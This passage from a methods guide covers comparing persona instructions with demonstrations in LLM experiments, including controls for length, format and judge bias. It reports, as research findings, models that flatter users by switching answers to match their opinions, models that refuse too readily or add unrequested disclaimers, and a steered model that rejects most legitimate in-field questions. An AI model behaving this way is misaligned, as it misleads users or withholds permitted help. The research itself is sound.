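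The demonstrations should cover topics that differ from those in the test. If a demonstration criticises a cover letter for vagueness, and the test text is another vague cover letter, the model can score well by repeating the criticism. For the reviewer, the demonstrations could use notices, letters and advertisements, and the test could use speeches, recipes and short stories. Comparing those results with results on a second test set of new notices and letters would show how much adoption falls as the topics move further from the demonstrations.

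Choi and Li's results suggest that choosing the examples whose statements most resemble the test statement does not always help. Three similar examples did better than three random ones on Llama-2 (84.6% to 79.7%), but slightly worse on Vicuna and GPT-J.

### Where the examples go

A developer can put examples in the system message, in the user message, or in separate conversation turns. In *LLM Shots*, Halil, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared placing them in the system and user messages, using 12 models and 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. Every prompt gave the instruction, then zero to four examples, then the question. They changed only where the system message ended and the user message began, so a prompt might have its first two examples in the system message and the rest in the user message.

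Moving parts of the prompt between the system and user messages made a statistically significant difference in 40% of Halil and colleagues' tests, where chance alone would give about 5%. For each number of examples from one to four, the highest combined score came from putting only the question in the user message and everything else in the system message. The best version, with three examples, scored only 1.3% above the baseline of no examples and everything in the user message. No layout scored highest on every model and benchmark, and they recommend testing case by case.

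Their benchmarks have right answers, so the results may not carry over to dispositions. Still, a set of examples can easily demonstrate something by accident. All four examples for the yes-or-no benchmark, for instance, had the answer True, so a model could also have picked up a habit of saying yes.

Cobbina and Zhou also tested placing the examples after the question, which Halil and colleagues did not. They put the same block of five examples at the start or end of either the system message or the user message. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, ten models averaged 34% with no examples, 69% or 70% with the examples in any of the three places before the question, and 45% with the examples after it. The differences among the three earlier places were under three percentage points and not significant. Small models tended to do best with the examples in the system message,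 while Llama 3 70B more often did best with them at the start of the user message.

The reviewer's demonstrations appear as real user and assistant turns, a format neither study used for its examples. Real turns may work differently, since a model may treat a pasted list as material to analyse, as Llama 3.3 70B did with the biographical answers. Pasted examples also tend to need a heading, and one such as "Reply in the style of these examples" adds an instruction to the demonstrations condition. So does the clause "answer in character", whose effect needs to be measured separately. Real turns avoid this problem because the format already shows who wrote what.

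### Choosing demonstrations by likelihood ratio

When more candidate demonstrations are available than the prompt can hold, Choi and Li's method, PICLe, offers a way to choose. It looks for examples that are likely under the persona and unlikely under the model as it stands, which is the same idea as choosing a well-written cover letter for the reviewer to criticise. Each candidate x gets the score

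δ(x) = log p_φ(x) − log p_θ(x)

Here p_θ(x) is the probability that the original model assigns to the text of x, and p_φ(x) is the probability assigned by a copy fine-tuned on the persona's statements. The difference is a log-likelihood ratio that estimates how much the example should raise the probability of the persona. Choi and Li scored 700 candidate statements for each persona and put the top three in the prompt, each with the persona's yes-or-no answer.

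On Llama-2, choosing examples this way raised the match with the persona from 65.5% without examples to 88.1%, compared with 79.7% for three random examples. Both halves of the formula were necessary, since choosing by the probability under either model alone gave about 72%.

For people who write their own demonstrations, the gain over random choice is probably closer to 1.6 percentage points than to 8.4, because they already know that their demonstrations fit the disposition. Half the candidates in the original pool were statements that the persona would reject, and the selection methods had no information about which ones. When Choi and Li restricted the pool to statements that fit the persona, three random examples reached 91.5% and the corresponding version of PICLe reached 93.1%.

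PICLe also tends to choose longer examples. For an interest in literature, it selected detailed statements about imagination and the pleasure of reading for hours, while selecting by the original model's probability alone produced "Books are an important part of my life." PICLe's score is summed over tokens, so a longer statement can accumulate a larger difference. A comparison that used PICLe's choices would need to account for their length.

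Later work has moved away from selecting examples. In *IROTE*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2025) instead search for a short first-person text to put in the prompt, such as "I mediate conflicts to maintain harmonious team dynamics". Over eight questionnaires and tasks on Qwen2.5-7B, their method averaged 83.4 out of 100, compared with 77.4 for PICLe and 67.7 for the unprompted model. On Mistral-7B the scores were 81.7, 78.0 and 68.1. They could not run PICLe on GPT-4o because they could not get the token probabilities it needs.

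Bai and colleagues argue that selected examples teach surface patterns that transfer poorly. They cite a moral questionnaire whose newer edition rephrases the items, on which Qwen did no better with PICLe's selected examples than with no prompt. But on a set of controversial questions, PICLe raised the same model's score from 32.7 to 79.1, so its examples sometimes transferred very well.

To adapt the likelihood ratio to the reviewer without fine-tuning, the experimenter computes the probability of each candidate reply with and without the instruction in the system message, and prefers replies with a large difference. Because this optimises the demonstrations, a fair comparison requires giving both prompts a similar amount of tuning, on questions outside the test set, or tuning neither.

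### Matching the information

The reviewer's prompts are not yet information-matched, because a reader would infer somewhat different dispositions from the two.

| Feature | Instruction | Demonstrations | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main fault first | Explicit | Visible in every reply | None needed |
| No praise | Explicit | Only an absence, easy to miss | Include texts with clear merits |
| Suggested repair | Not mentioned | In the reply about the notice, not in the one about the letter | Keep the set mixed |
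| Length of reply | Not mentioned | Visible | Vary it, or add it to the instruction |
| Kinds of text covered | Any text | Only the kinds in the set | Use eight different kinds |

The experimenter can match the prompts by deriving the instruction from the demonstrations. The experimenter shows the eight exchanges to several people who have not seen the instruction, asks each to write down the rule behind the replies, and keeps what most of them wrote. If they all add that the reviewer is brief, the experimenter can put brevity into the instruction or make some of the replies longer. A model can also infer the rule, as when Davidson and colleagues had one write candidate instructions from examples of a task.

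Bai and colleagues' method includes an automated version of this step. A model produces behaviour that fits a candidate description, then rewrites the description to account for the behaviour, dropping details that the candidates do not share. The method then selects the description that elicits the trait most strongly. Someone who wants the instruction and the demonstrations to carry the same information should leave out this selection, because it strengthens the instruction while the demonstrations stay the same.

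The experimenter can also start with the instruction and use it to produce the demonstrations. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) did this for fictitious chatbots with odd habits, such as always answering in German or using words that begin with vowels. They gave a model a description of the habit and had it answer 100 questions. A program then scored the answers and kept only those that showed the habit clearly. For the vowel habit, this meant that at least 90% of the words began with vowels. They took the ten longest of the remaining answers and turned a sample of them into user and assistant messages, without the description.

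For the reviewer, the model could review 50 texts under the instruction, and a judge could keep the replies that put the main fault first and contain no praise. Eight of these drawn at random would make a better set than the eight longest, which would teach the model to write at length. Without this filter, if the instruction worked only 60% of the time, about 40% of the demonstrations would show the wrong behaviour.

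Neither direction guarantees a match, so the finished prompts are worth checking. One group of readers sees the instruction, another sees the demonstrations, and both judge whether the same new replies fit the disposition. If the groups disagree mostly about replies that suggest a repair, for instance, the prompts still differ on that point.

### How a leak spoils the comparison

A demonstration leaks the instruction if it names the disposition it is meant to show. For example, the reviewer's reply about the water supply might begin "As a strict reviewer, I'll skip the compliments." The demonstrations condition would then contain an instruction, and the experimenter would be comparing two hybrids.

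The invented numbers from the belief-updating example show how much this can distort the results. Four demonstrations alone gave 12% adoption, the instruction alone also gave 12%, the two together gave 50%, and a prompt with neither gave 2%. Suppose that the leaked sentence has the same effect as the instruction, and that repeating the instruction adds nothing. The demonstrations alone now reach 50%, and so does the hybrid. The interaction changes from +28 percentage points to −10, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that demonstrations are strong and that instructions add nothing to them.

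Replies that a model wrote under an instruction are especially likely to leak that instruction, because models tend to acknowledge what they have been told. When Imran and colleagues generated examples for fine-tuning, they kept the chatbot's name out of the system message so that it could not appear in a reply. They also checked their written descriptions by hand for examples of the behaviour, since an instruction that quotes a model reply contains a demonstration.

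The user's side of a demonstration can also leak instructions. If the user writes "Be brutal, I can take it", the message is an instruction, and it gives the model reason to think that harshness is appropriate only on request. A search for words such as "praise", "compliment", "fault", "strict" and "honest" will catch the obvious cases on both sides of the exchange. Someone then has to read the rest, because "I'll get straight to the point" contains none of those words but still announces how the reviewer will behave.

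## Keeping length and format from deciding the result

Suppose the reviewer's two-sentence instruction takes 24 tokens and the eight demonstrations take 480 (both counts are invented). The demonstrations then make the prompt twenty times as long and give it the form of a conversation. They sit right before the text to review, while the instruction stays at the top, and they show the model replies of a sentence or two, which it may copy. Any of these differences could change the adoption rate even if the model learned nothing from the demonstrations about faults and praise.

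### Total length

Extra text can lower a model's accuracy even when it contains nothing relevant to the task. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of essays between the information needed and the question. They also had the models recite the problems to check that the models could still retrieve all the information. Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 problems from the MMLU knowledge test without an error, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%.

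Blank spaces also hurt performance. In one example, a model was given x1 = 100 and x2 = x1, followed by 25,000 spaces and a question about x2 + 46. It worked out that x2 was 100, but three lines later wrote that it did not have the value of x2.

Du and colleagues then hid the filler from two of the models, so that only the distance between the information and the question changed. Llama's accuracy on MMLU still fell from 62.8% without filler by 11.3 percentage points with 3,750 hidden tokens and by 21.1 with 30,000. Blank spaces did less harm to commercial models. GPT-4o lost 2.1 points on MMLU with 7,500 spaces and 1.0 with 30,000, and Gemini 2.0 improved on school arithmetic.

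It is hard to say how much of this applies to persona prompts. The shortest filler in these tests was about eight times as long as the reviewer's demonstrations, although a prompt with 48 examples could come close to that length. The tests also measured accuracy, and a model that gets a sum wrong may still keep up a writing style.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested prompts of a more usual length while developing PRISM, a method for training a model to use a persona only where it helps. They wrote twelve personas in versions of about 5, 75 and 150 tokens. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with the longest. Refusals rose with a "safety monitor" persona. On JailbreakBench, a set of attempts to trick a model into harmful answers, the model refused 42 of 79 prompts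 without the persona, 49 with the shortest version and 56 with the longest.

Hu and colleagues conclude that longer personas reduce factual recall more and improve safety more. But their longer personas also have more content. The shortest safety persona is "You are a safety monitor", while the longest includes instructions to consider the intent behind a request and suggest safer alternatives. Without a version padded with filler, the effects of length and content can't be separated.

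Another of their comparisons, which averages the results over all twelve personas, comes closer to separating them, since most of the personas had nothing to do with the question. On Qwen2.5-7B this average was 66.9% on MMLU, against 71.7% with no persona and 69.0% with a persona chosen to suit the subject. Irrelevant personas therefore also lowered accuracy, which could be an effect of length or of having any persona at all. The average had little effect on refusals, however. Over three safety benchmarks the model refused 60.3% of prompts with no persona, 59.4% on average over the twelve, and 67.3% with the persona meant for safety. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B showed the same pattern. The average is not a perfect control, since the twelve include the safety monitor and a "compliant" persona that probably has the opposite effect. Still, it suggests that in prompts of this size, length is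 a bigger concern when measuring accuracy than when measuring refusals.

With models trained on the output of a reasoning model, almost any persona seemed to help on some subjects. One such model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, scored 5.35 out of 10 on reasoning questions with no persona, an average of 6.24 across the twelve personas, and 6.35 with the reasoning persona. These scores are rough because there were only ten questions. But an experimenter who tested only the reasoning persona would have credited its wording with a gain that nearly any persona produced.

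### Dialogue format and layout

In 2023, small changes in layout looked like a serious problem for comparing prompts. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested ten randomly chosen prompt layouts for each of 53 tasks. They might put "Passage" in capitals, replace a colon with a dash or add a line break, but they kept the examples and their order fixed. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst layouts had a median of 7.5 percentage points and reached 76 points with LLaMA-2-13B. A layout that suited one model often did not suit another, so there was no generally good layout to recommend. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least two points under one layout, another layout reversed their order by at least two points 14% of the time.

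In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) attribute much of this to the scoring method. They tested seven models with twelve prompt templates. When they scored Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, by which answer option it gave the highest probability, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second model graded Gemma-2's written answers instead, the standard deviation was half a point. Sclar and colleagues also scored mostly by probability, so the older spreads were probably too large. Hua and colleagues did not rerun the same tasks, though, so some of that spread may have been real.

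This is reassuring for experiments on dispositions, where a judge normally reads the whole reply, but layout can still matter. Hua and colleagues also had people check answers to the same questions under all twelve templates, and for 73% of the questions all twelve answers got the same verdict. For the other 27%, at least one template changed the verdict, though these changes roughly cancelled in the average. They might not cancel if every demonstration prompt had one layout and every instruction prompt another.

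Demonstrations and instructions also differ by much more than punctuation. When Davidson and colleagues compared the two on tasks, they left out six classification datasets because the demonstrations showed the model what form the answer should take and the instructions often did not. On those datasets, the comparison would have measured whether the model knew the format.

Ansari (2026) faced a similar problem in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, which asks how chat training changes the "random" numbers that models pick. The base models completed a text that ended exactly where a number had to come next, while the chat models could begin their replies with anything. Ansari therefore began the chat models' replies with "Answer: " before comparing them. But with this opening, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave a bare number with a probability below one in ten thousand.

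The wording and layout of the judge's prompt may also affect the result. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a test of two equivalent judge prompts on ten questions. One judge preferred the same answer under both prompts on eight of the questions, and another judge did so on seven. Ten questions are far too few to estimate a rate, but the disagreements are reason enough to use the same judge prompt for every condition and to repeat the scoring with a second prompt.

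### Position

In the demonstrations condition, the model reads a review without praise immediately before the test text. In the instruction condition, the instruction comes immediately before the test text, but in the hybrid 480 tokens separate the two. The instruction could therefore seem to contribute little to the hybrid merely because it is further from the test text.

Total length lowers accuracy separately from the distance between the information and the question. When Du and colleagues used only blank spaces as filler and put them before the information, so that the information stood right next to the question, accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. How much position matters depends on the model. Hu and colleagues found that personas helped more and harmed less in the system message than in the user message on Llama, but that the choice hardly mattered for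 Qwen or Mixtral. Cobbina and Zhou found that examples did far worse after the question than before it, which shows that a bad position can outweigh most other choices.

The remedy is to keep the instruction the same distance from the test text in every condition that includes it, using other text to fill the gap when there are no demonstrations.

### Length of the replies

Unlike many instructions, a set of demonstrations always shows the model a reply length. To test whether the model copies that length, an experimenter can write each of the eight reviews in two versions, one of about 20 words and one of about 80, with the same fault in both, and count the words in the replies to the test texts.

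If the model copies the length of its demonstrations, this matters because length alone changes measured adoption. A reviewer who writes 200 words has more room to include a compliment than one who writes 20, so short demonstrations would make the model look stricter. For a disposition such as admitting doubt, short demonstrations would instead lower measured adoption, since a short reply has fewer places to admit it.

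The judge can add its own bias. Hu and colleagues had Mistral-7B grade its own answers from 1 to 10, with and without a mathematician persona, and the persona's answer won 68 of 100 comparisons. Under a separate judge, the same persona lowered Mistral's mathematics score from 9.05 to 6.10. Hu and colleagues attributed the contradiction to the longer, step-by-step answers the persona produced. They switched to showing the judge both answers at once, in both orders, and counted a win only if the persona's answer won twice. Swapping the order corrects for a preference for whichever answer comes first, but by itself it can't correct for a preference for length, because a judge that favors long answers can pick the longer one both times.

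### Neutral demonstrations

The most useful control is a set of exchanges that has the same format and length as the demonstrations but doesn't show the disposition. If the reviewer's demonstrations beat these exchanges, the difference cannot come from the number of messages or the length of the prompt.

Neutral exchanges are harder to write for a disposition than for a task. For a task, an experimenter can shuffle the answers, as in the spoiled prompts about capitals. Shuffling the reviews would leave the disposition intact, because a review paired with the wrong cover letter would still complain without praising.

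Ordinary reviews that open with a compliment are no better. They look exactly like the demonstrations but show the opposite disposition. In the belief-updating formula they would count as evidence against the strict reviewer, so comparing the real demonstrations with them would make the real ones look stronger than they are.

A better choice is to keep the user's texts and change what the user asks. Under the notice about the water supply, the user could write "What is this notice about?" and the assistant could reply, "It tells the people who live in the building that the water supply may go off at some point next week." This reply has 21 words, the same as the original review of the notice, but contains no judgement. Doing this for all eight texts keeps the topics, the number of messages and the length of each reply almost unchanged.

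The neutral exchanges still demonstrate some of the disposition. Their plain factual replies also contain no praise, so eight of them may make the model a little less likely to pay compliments. The experimenter can measure this effect by comparing the model's behavior after the neutral exchanges with its behavior after no exchanges.

### Filler for the instruction

When the instruction is absent, other text should take its place in the system message. Davidson and colleagues made such replacements in three ways for their work on function vectors. Each replacement roughly matches the original instruction in length and in the probability the model assigns it, because a very improbable string might disrupt the model regardless of its content.

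*Token sequences of equal probability* are built one token at a time. At each step, the program finds tokens that would continue the filler with nearly the same log-probability that the model gave to the real instruction's token at that point. It starts with a tolerance of 0.1, widens it until at least one token qualifies, and picks a qualifying token at random. The result is usually gibberish. For "Create an opposing term", an instruction to give antonyms, one replacement was "Success bearings line example".

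*Real text* comes from a collection of Wikipedia articles. The program collects about 65,000 openings of up to 64 tokens, often several from the same passage. It then selects at least 100 that are closest in length to the instruction, and from those keeps the closest in log-probability. One of the replacements for the same instruction was "The adult cattle egret".

*Specifications of other tasks* go through the same selection, but the candidates are instructions for something else, such as "Provide the plural version".

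For the reviewer, a replacement of this last kind could be: "When someone gives you a date, write out the month as a word. Do not abbreviate any part of the date." It has the same number of words as the real instruction and almost the same grammar, and the experimenter can choose test texts to which it never applies.

The choice between them affects what the comparison measures. Davidson and colleagues point out that an instruction for another task still indicates that there is a task, while gibberish and encyclopedia text do not. Comparing the reviewer's instruction with the rule about dates therefore isolates the effect of what the instruction asks for, while comparing it with a sentence about egrets also includes the effect of being given any rule at all. Davidson and colleagues averaged over the three kinds, which is sensible when there is no strong reason to prefer one.

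Many commercial models do not provide probabilities for the text of a prompt, so experimenters cannot always match prompts on probability directly. They can then either match length alone or use probabilities from an open model and hope that these are similar to the commercial model's.

### Matching the instruction to the demonstrations

An experimenter can make the instruction as long as the demonstrations by expanding it rather than adding filler. They could expand the reviewer's two sentences to about 500 tokens by restating the rule in different words, giving reasons for it and describing when it applies. The new text should not add rules. Eliav's results show that models follow a list of rules less completely as it grows, so a longer list would introduce another reason for failure.

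It is often easier to shorten the demonstrations than to pad the instruction. A single 60-token exchange needs hardly any padding to match a 60-token instruction. Repeating the comparison at 120, 240 and 480 tokens also shows whether the better prompt changes with length.

The experimenter can remove the dialogue format but keep the examples by retelling them as prose in the system message. The first demonstration could become: "A resident showed an assistant a notice about the water supply. The assistant answered that nobody who read it would know when to fill a kettle, and said to put the day and the hours in the first line." The prose describes what happened without telling the model to do the same. If the demonstrations work much better as real turns than as prose, part of their effect comes from the format. Some of that difference may come from the move to the system message, so on models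 where placement matters, the experimenter should also try the prose in the first user message.

### The conditions together

The table below lists nine conditions for the reviewer. "Date rule" is the filler sentence about months, and "neutral" means the eight exchanges in which the assistant only says what each text is about. All the numbers are invented. Token counts should include the markers that the chat template adds, since sixteen short messages contain many more of them than one long message does.

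| Condition | System message | Earlier turns | Tokens | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | None | 0 | 5% |
| Instruction | The two sentences | None | 24 | 60% |
| Demonstrations | None | Eight reviews | 480 | 70% |
| Hybrid | The two sentences | Eight reviews | 504 | 92% |
| All filler | Date rule | Eight neutral | 504 | 15% |
| Instruction plus filler | The two sentences | Eight neutral | 504 | 75% |
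| Demonstrations plus filler | Date rule | Eight reviews | 504 | 69% |
| Long instruction | The rule explained at length | None | 504 | 72% |
| Prose | The eight reviews retold | None | 504 | 55% |

In the four basic conditions, demonstrations beat the instruction by 10 points, but when length and format are equal, the instruction wins by 6. A plausible explanation is that the neutral exchanges lead the model to answer briefly, which leaves less room for praise, so the instruction benefits from a conversation just as the demonstrations did.

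| Comparison | Difference in points | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| All filler against neither | +10 | A longer prompt in the form of a conversation |
| Instruction plus filler against all filler | +60 | What the instruction asks for |
| Demonstrations plus filler against all filler | +54 | What the eight reviews show |
| Instruction plus filler against demonstrations plus filler | +6 | Instruction against demonstrations at equal length and format |
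| Demonstrations plus filler against prose | +14 | Real turns instead of a retelling |
| Long instruction against instruction | +12 | Length and elaboration together |

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the instruction's position. That requires a variant of the instruction-plus-filler prompt that moves the two-sentence instruction from the system message to the final user message, just before the test text. The length and the exchanges stay the same, so any difference in the results must come from the instruction's position.

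The date rule is also useful for models whose chat template inserts a default system message when the developer supplies none, because that message can affect results a lot. When Hu and colleagues replaced the default with an empty message, accuracy on MMLU fell from 68.4% to 64.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, though only from 71.7% to 71.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. In the four conditions that combine a system message with earlier turns, the developer's text always replaces the default.

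The matched four (all filler, instruction plus filler, demonstrations plus filler, and hybrid) also give a cleaner estimate of the interaction. In the basic four, only the demonstrations and the hybrid use the conversation format, so the format's effect cancels out of the interaction if it adds the same amount to the log-odds with the instruction as without it. It doesn't cancel in the invented numbers, where a neutral conversation adds 1.2 to the log-odds without the instruction and 0.7 with it. The interaction is −1.8 in the basic four and −1.2 in the matched four, so about a third of the apparent interference between instruction and demonstrations came from the format.

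An experimenter who can't run all nine conditions should keep the matched four and add "neither". They are enough to answer most of the questions that the basic four leave open.

### Several layouts at random

Everything so far assumes one layout, and a result could depend on that layout. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of scores over several plausible layouts instead of a single score, and their procedure is easy to adapt.

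The experimenter lists the formatting choices that should not affect the result. When the demonstrations are real chat turns, the chat template fixes the markers, but the way the user presents a text can still vary: in quotation marks or after a line break, with or without "Here's my draft:", and with the question before or after it. Four such choices with two options each give 16 layouts. The experimenter draws perhaps ten of them at random and uses the same ten in every condition, so that no condition gets more favorable layouts than another. Within a prompt, the demonstrations and the test text should share a layout, since a mismatch would itself change the format.

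Running every test text under every layout requires ten times as many replies. A smaller design assigns each test text one layout at random and keeps that pairing in all conditions. The average then doesn't depend on a single layout, but there are fewer replies for estimating the effect of any particular layout.

Sclar and colleagues also wrote a program, FormatSpread, that looks for the best and worst layouts among many. It keeps a running estimate of each layout's accuracy and tries the next batch of questions on one that could be the best. Halfway through its budget, it starts looking for the worst. With GPT-3.5 it covered 320 layouts per task for under $10 on average, and found a median spread of 6.4 points. The search would be more expensive for a disposition, because a judge would have to assess the answer to each question. It is most useful for testing a claim that a prompt works in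 any layout, because one bad layout is enough to refute that claim.

### Adjusting for reply length

If replies differ in length despite matched prompts, the experimenter can adjust the scores afterwards. The best-known example is the *length-controlled win rate* used by AlpacaEval, an automatic ranking of chat models. A win rate is the share of questions on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's, and a model could raise it by writing more. The adjustment fits a model of the judge's choices. In simplified form, for models A and B and a question x:

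log-odds(A wins on x) = θ + φ·tanh(Δ) + ψₓ

Here θ is the advantage of A over B, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers in standard deviations, and ψₓ adjusts for questions that favour one of the models. Because tanh levels off, a very large difference in length has little more effect than a large one. The fitted φ measures how much the judge's choices depend on length. Setting Δ to zero and averaging over the questions gives an estimate of how often A would win if the answers were equally long.

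The same idea works for adoption. The experimenter fits

log-odds(adoption) = α + β·log₂(words/80) + u

where α belongs to the condition, u to the test text, and β is the change in log-odds each time the reply doubles in length. The figure of 80 words is an arbitrary common length at which to compare the conditions.

In an invented example that leaves out u, every reply has 40 words in the demonstrations condition and 160 in the instruction condition. Adoption is 73% with demonstrations and 50% with the instruction, or 1 and 0 in log-odds. β is −0.4 because longer reviews contain more praise. Adjusting both conditions to 80-word replies lowers the log-odds to 0.6 with demonstrations and raises them to 0.4 with the instruction. The adjusted rates are 65% and 60%, so most of the 23-point gap came from length.

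The adjustment is not trustworthy in this example because no reply in either condition has 80 words, so both adjusted rates are guesses. The estimate of β also has to come from variation in length within each condition, and here there is none. If the lengths hardly overlap between conditions, it is better to generate new replies than to adjust. The experimenter can add "Answer in about 80 words" to the test message in every condition, or rewrite the demonstrations so that their average length matches the model's usual replies.

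A more basic problem is that the prompt itself changes the length. A reviewer who leaves out praise will write less for that reason alone, so adjusting for length removes part of the effect being measured. If brevity is part of the target disposition, as it is for a terse persona, the scores should not be adjusted for length. Otherwise, both the raw and adjusted rates are worth reporting.

### What cannot be matched

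Filler can itself change a model's score. Davidson and colleagues' demonstrations with shuffled answers were supposed to carry no useful information about the task. Yet Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 17.9% of answers right after ten of them, compared with 7.7% when it saw the question alone. Presumably it learned from the shuffled answers what kind of answer to give, such as the name of a city. The smallest base model's score instead fell from 17.8% to 13.0%, so a constant correction wouldn't work. Hiding the filler doesn't solve the problem either. In Du and colleagues' programming task, 30,000 blank spaces lowered Llama's score by 19.4 points, and the same number of hidden tokens lowered it by 50 points.

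Padding an instruction also changes the instruction. Unrelated text may bury it, repetition makes it more emphatic, and explanation adds information that the short version lacked. Even if 500 tokens on how to begin a review added no information, their length would suggest that the developer cares a great deal about it. A 504-token instruction is also still one message, while the demonstrations are sixteen. Splitting the instruction across sixteen messages would create a strange conversation in which someone keeps repeating a rule.

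An experimenter can use several controls that are flawed in different ways. If the eight reviews beat the short instruction, the repeated one, the explained one and the one surrounded by neutral exchanges, length is an unlikely explanation. If they beat only the instruction padded with unrelated text, the padding probably explains the difference.

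## Scoring adoption and testing the difference

Taubenfeld and colleagues' questionnaire results are already a reason to score the strict reviewer's reviews rather than ask it how it gives feedback, even though asking would be quicker. Other studies have measured how much self-description differs from behaviour.

### Self-description and behaviour

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 chat models two questionnaires written for people, one on the Big Five personality traits and one on self-regulation. The models also did tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, two kinds of honesty, and sycophancy. In the sycophancy task, a model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again preceded by a user's opposing opinion, and scored higher if it changed its answer. They ran each item 27 times per model, three times for each combination of three system prompts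 and three sampling temperatures. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction psychologists find in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

They also prompted the models to be agreeable, then fit a logistic regression to predict from a model's scores whether the persona was in the prompt. A one-standard-deviation increase in self-reported agreeableness raised the log-odds of the persona by 3.95, while the same increase in sycophancy raised them by 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Across three ways of writing the persona, the coefficient for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32.

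Part of this gap may come from the choice of task. Han and colleagues expected agreeable models to be sycophantic because agreeable people tend to be, but a persona built from words for agreeableness doesn't obviously call for a model to change its answer to a moral dilemma. Testing behaviour that the prompt does call for is safer.

Another possible explanation is that questionnaires for people don't fit language models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 new items about things models do, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The average correlation between the models' answers and 151 people's ratings of their replies to ordinary requests was 0.09. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it as much more guarded.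 Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, found a similar gap in records of 80 models working as agents, where the average absolute correlation between behaviour and self-reported Big Five scores was 0.11.

The last two studies compare models in their default state, so they don't show how much a prompt changes each measure. But there is a separate reason to avoid questionnaires when comparing instructions with demonstrations. An instruction such as "You are a strict reviewer" gives the model words to describe itself, which the demonstrations don't, so the instruction would probably score higher on a questionnaire even if both prompts produced the same reviews.

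### Replies that adopt the disposition and are still bad

Adoption should not be the only score. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, strengthened system prompts by changing how a model picks each token. They computed the model's raw scores for the next token (its *logits*, z) under the prompt and under a default prompt, and added a multiple of the difference:

z = z(prompt) + α · [z(prompt) − z(default)]

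In one test, the prompt told models to answer questions in a single field, such as medicine, and refuse all others. Raising α from 0 to 2 increased Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate for questions outside its field from 17.9% to 80.7%, but reduced its acceptance rate for questions inside the field from 98.9% to 43.9%. Dong and colleagues describe acceptance as stable, which seems inconsistent with these figures. Anyone who scored only refusals would have picked the strongest setting and missed the drop in acceptance.

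The reviewer needs a similar check. Some held-out messages should be ones where the disposition doesn't apply, such as a request for a train time, and the experimenter should count how often the model finds fault in its replies to those too.

Demonstrations also carry the risk that the model copies them. *Towards Customized Multimodal Role-Play* (2026) reports this for trained models, whose replies repeated the template of the training examples and could still fit the character's personality. The researchers therefore had a judge read 20 exchanges together and rate their diversity from 1 to 7. If the reviewer tells every writer that nobody will know when to fill a kettle, each reply could pass the rubric, and only someone who reads several together will notice the repetition.

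### Writing the rubric and blinding the judge

Judges of role-play tend to let fluency, length, theatricality and fidelity to the persona run together into one impression, a problem that *TRACE Bench* (2026) calls criterion entanglement. Narrow yes-or-no questions make this less likely. For the reviewer, they could be:

> 1. Is the reply's first comment on the text a criticism?
> 2. Does the reply avoid raising a more serious fault later?
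> 3. Does the reply avoid praising any part of the text?

A reply counts as adoption if all three answers are yes. A separate score measures whether the reply makes sense as a comment on this particular text. *PsyMem* (2025) likewise evaluates coherence separately from fidelity to the character.

Some dispositions come in degrees. Lu and colleagues had their judge label each reply as full, partial or no role-play, where partial meant that the model still called itself an AI but showed some of the role. An experimenter who uses such labels has to decide before seeing the results whether partial cases count as adoption, because the choice could favour one kind of prompt.

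The judge should see the test text and the reply, but not the prompt or the condition's name, and should receive replies from all conditions in shuffled order. Blinding is imperfect because a reply can reveal its condition, for instance by opening with "As instructed, I'll skip the compliments." The experimenter can rescore such replies with the opening removed and see whether the verdict changes.

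A language model may not be able to score adoption reliably. *PersonaEval* (2025) tested a more basic skill, whether models could tell from a dialogue which character was speaking, and concluded that they were not yet reliable enough to judge role-play. Reasoning ability helped, but fine-tuning on role-play data did not and sometimes made the models worse at the task. Newer judges may well do better, but *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (2025) notes that there is no established best practice for judging role-play with a language model, so each experiment has to validate its own judge.

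A second judge from another developer will catch errors peculiar to the first, but not errors that both make. Contreras used three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and let none of them rate models from its own developer. Their combined verbosity ratings still correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. Part of that gap comes from noise in the human ratings, which limited any correlation with them to about 0.56. But on a broad trait covering how well a model adapts and engages, the judges agreed with the models' self-descriptions at 0.53 and people at only 0.18, so a researcher who had validated the questionnaire against judges alone would have thought it worked.

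Edited replies can directly test whether surface markers affect the judge's verdicts. The experimenter adds "Let me be blunt" to the start of an ordinary, complimentary review, or adds "My dear sir" to an ordinary answer when the target persona is a Victorian naturalist. The judge should reject both. A second set of edits lengthens or shortens replies without changing what they criticise, and the verdicts should stay the same. If they change, it is better to fix the rubric than to rely on adjusting for reply length afterwards.

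### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

People should label a random sample of replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample gives the judge's *sensitivity* q₁, the share of adopting replies it recognises, and its *specificity* q₀, the share of non-adopting replies it rejects. If the true adoption rate is θ, the judge will on average report

p = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)·(1 − q₀)

and solving for θ gives the correction:

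θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)
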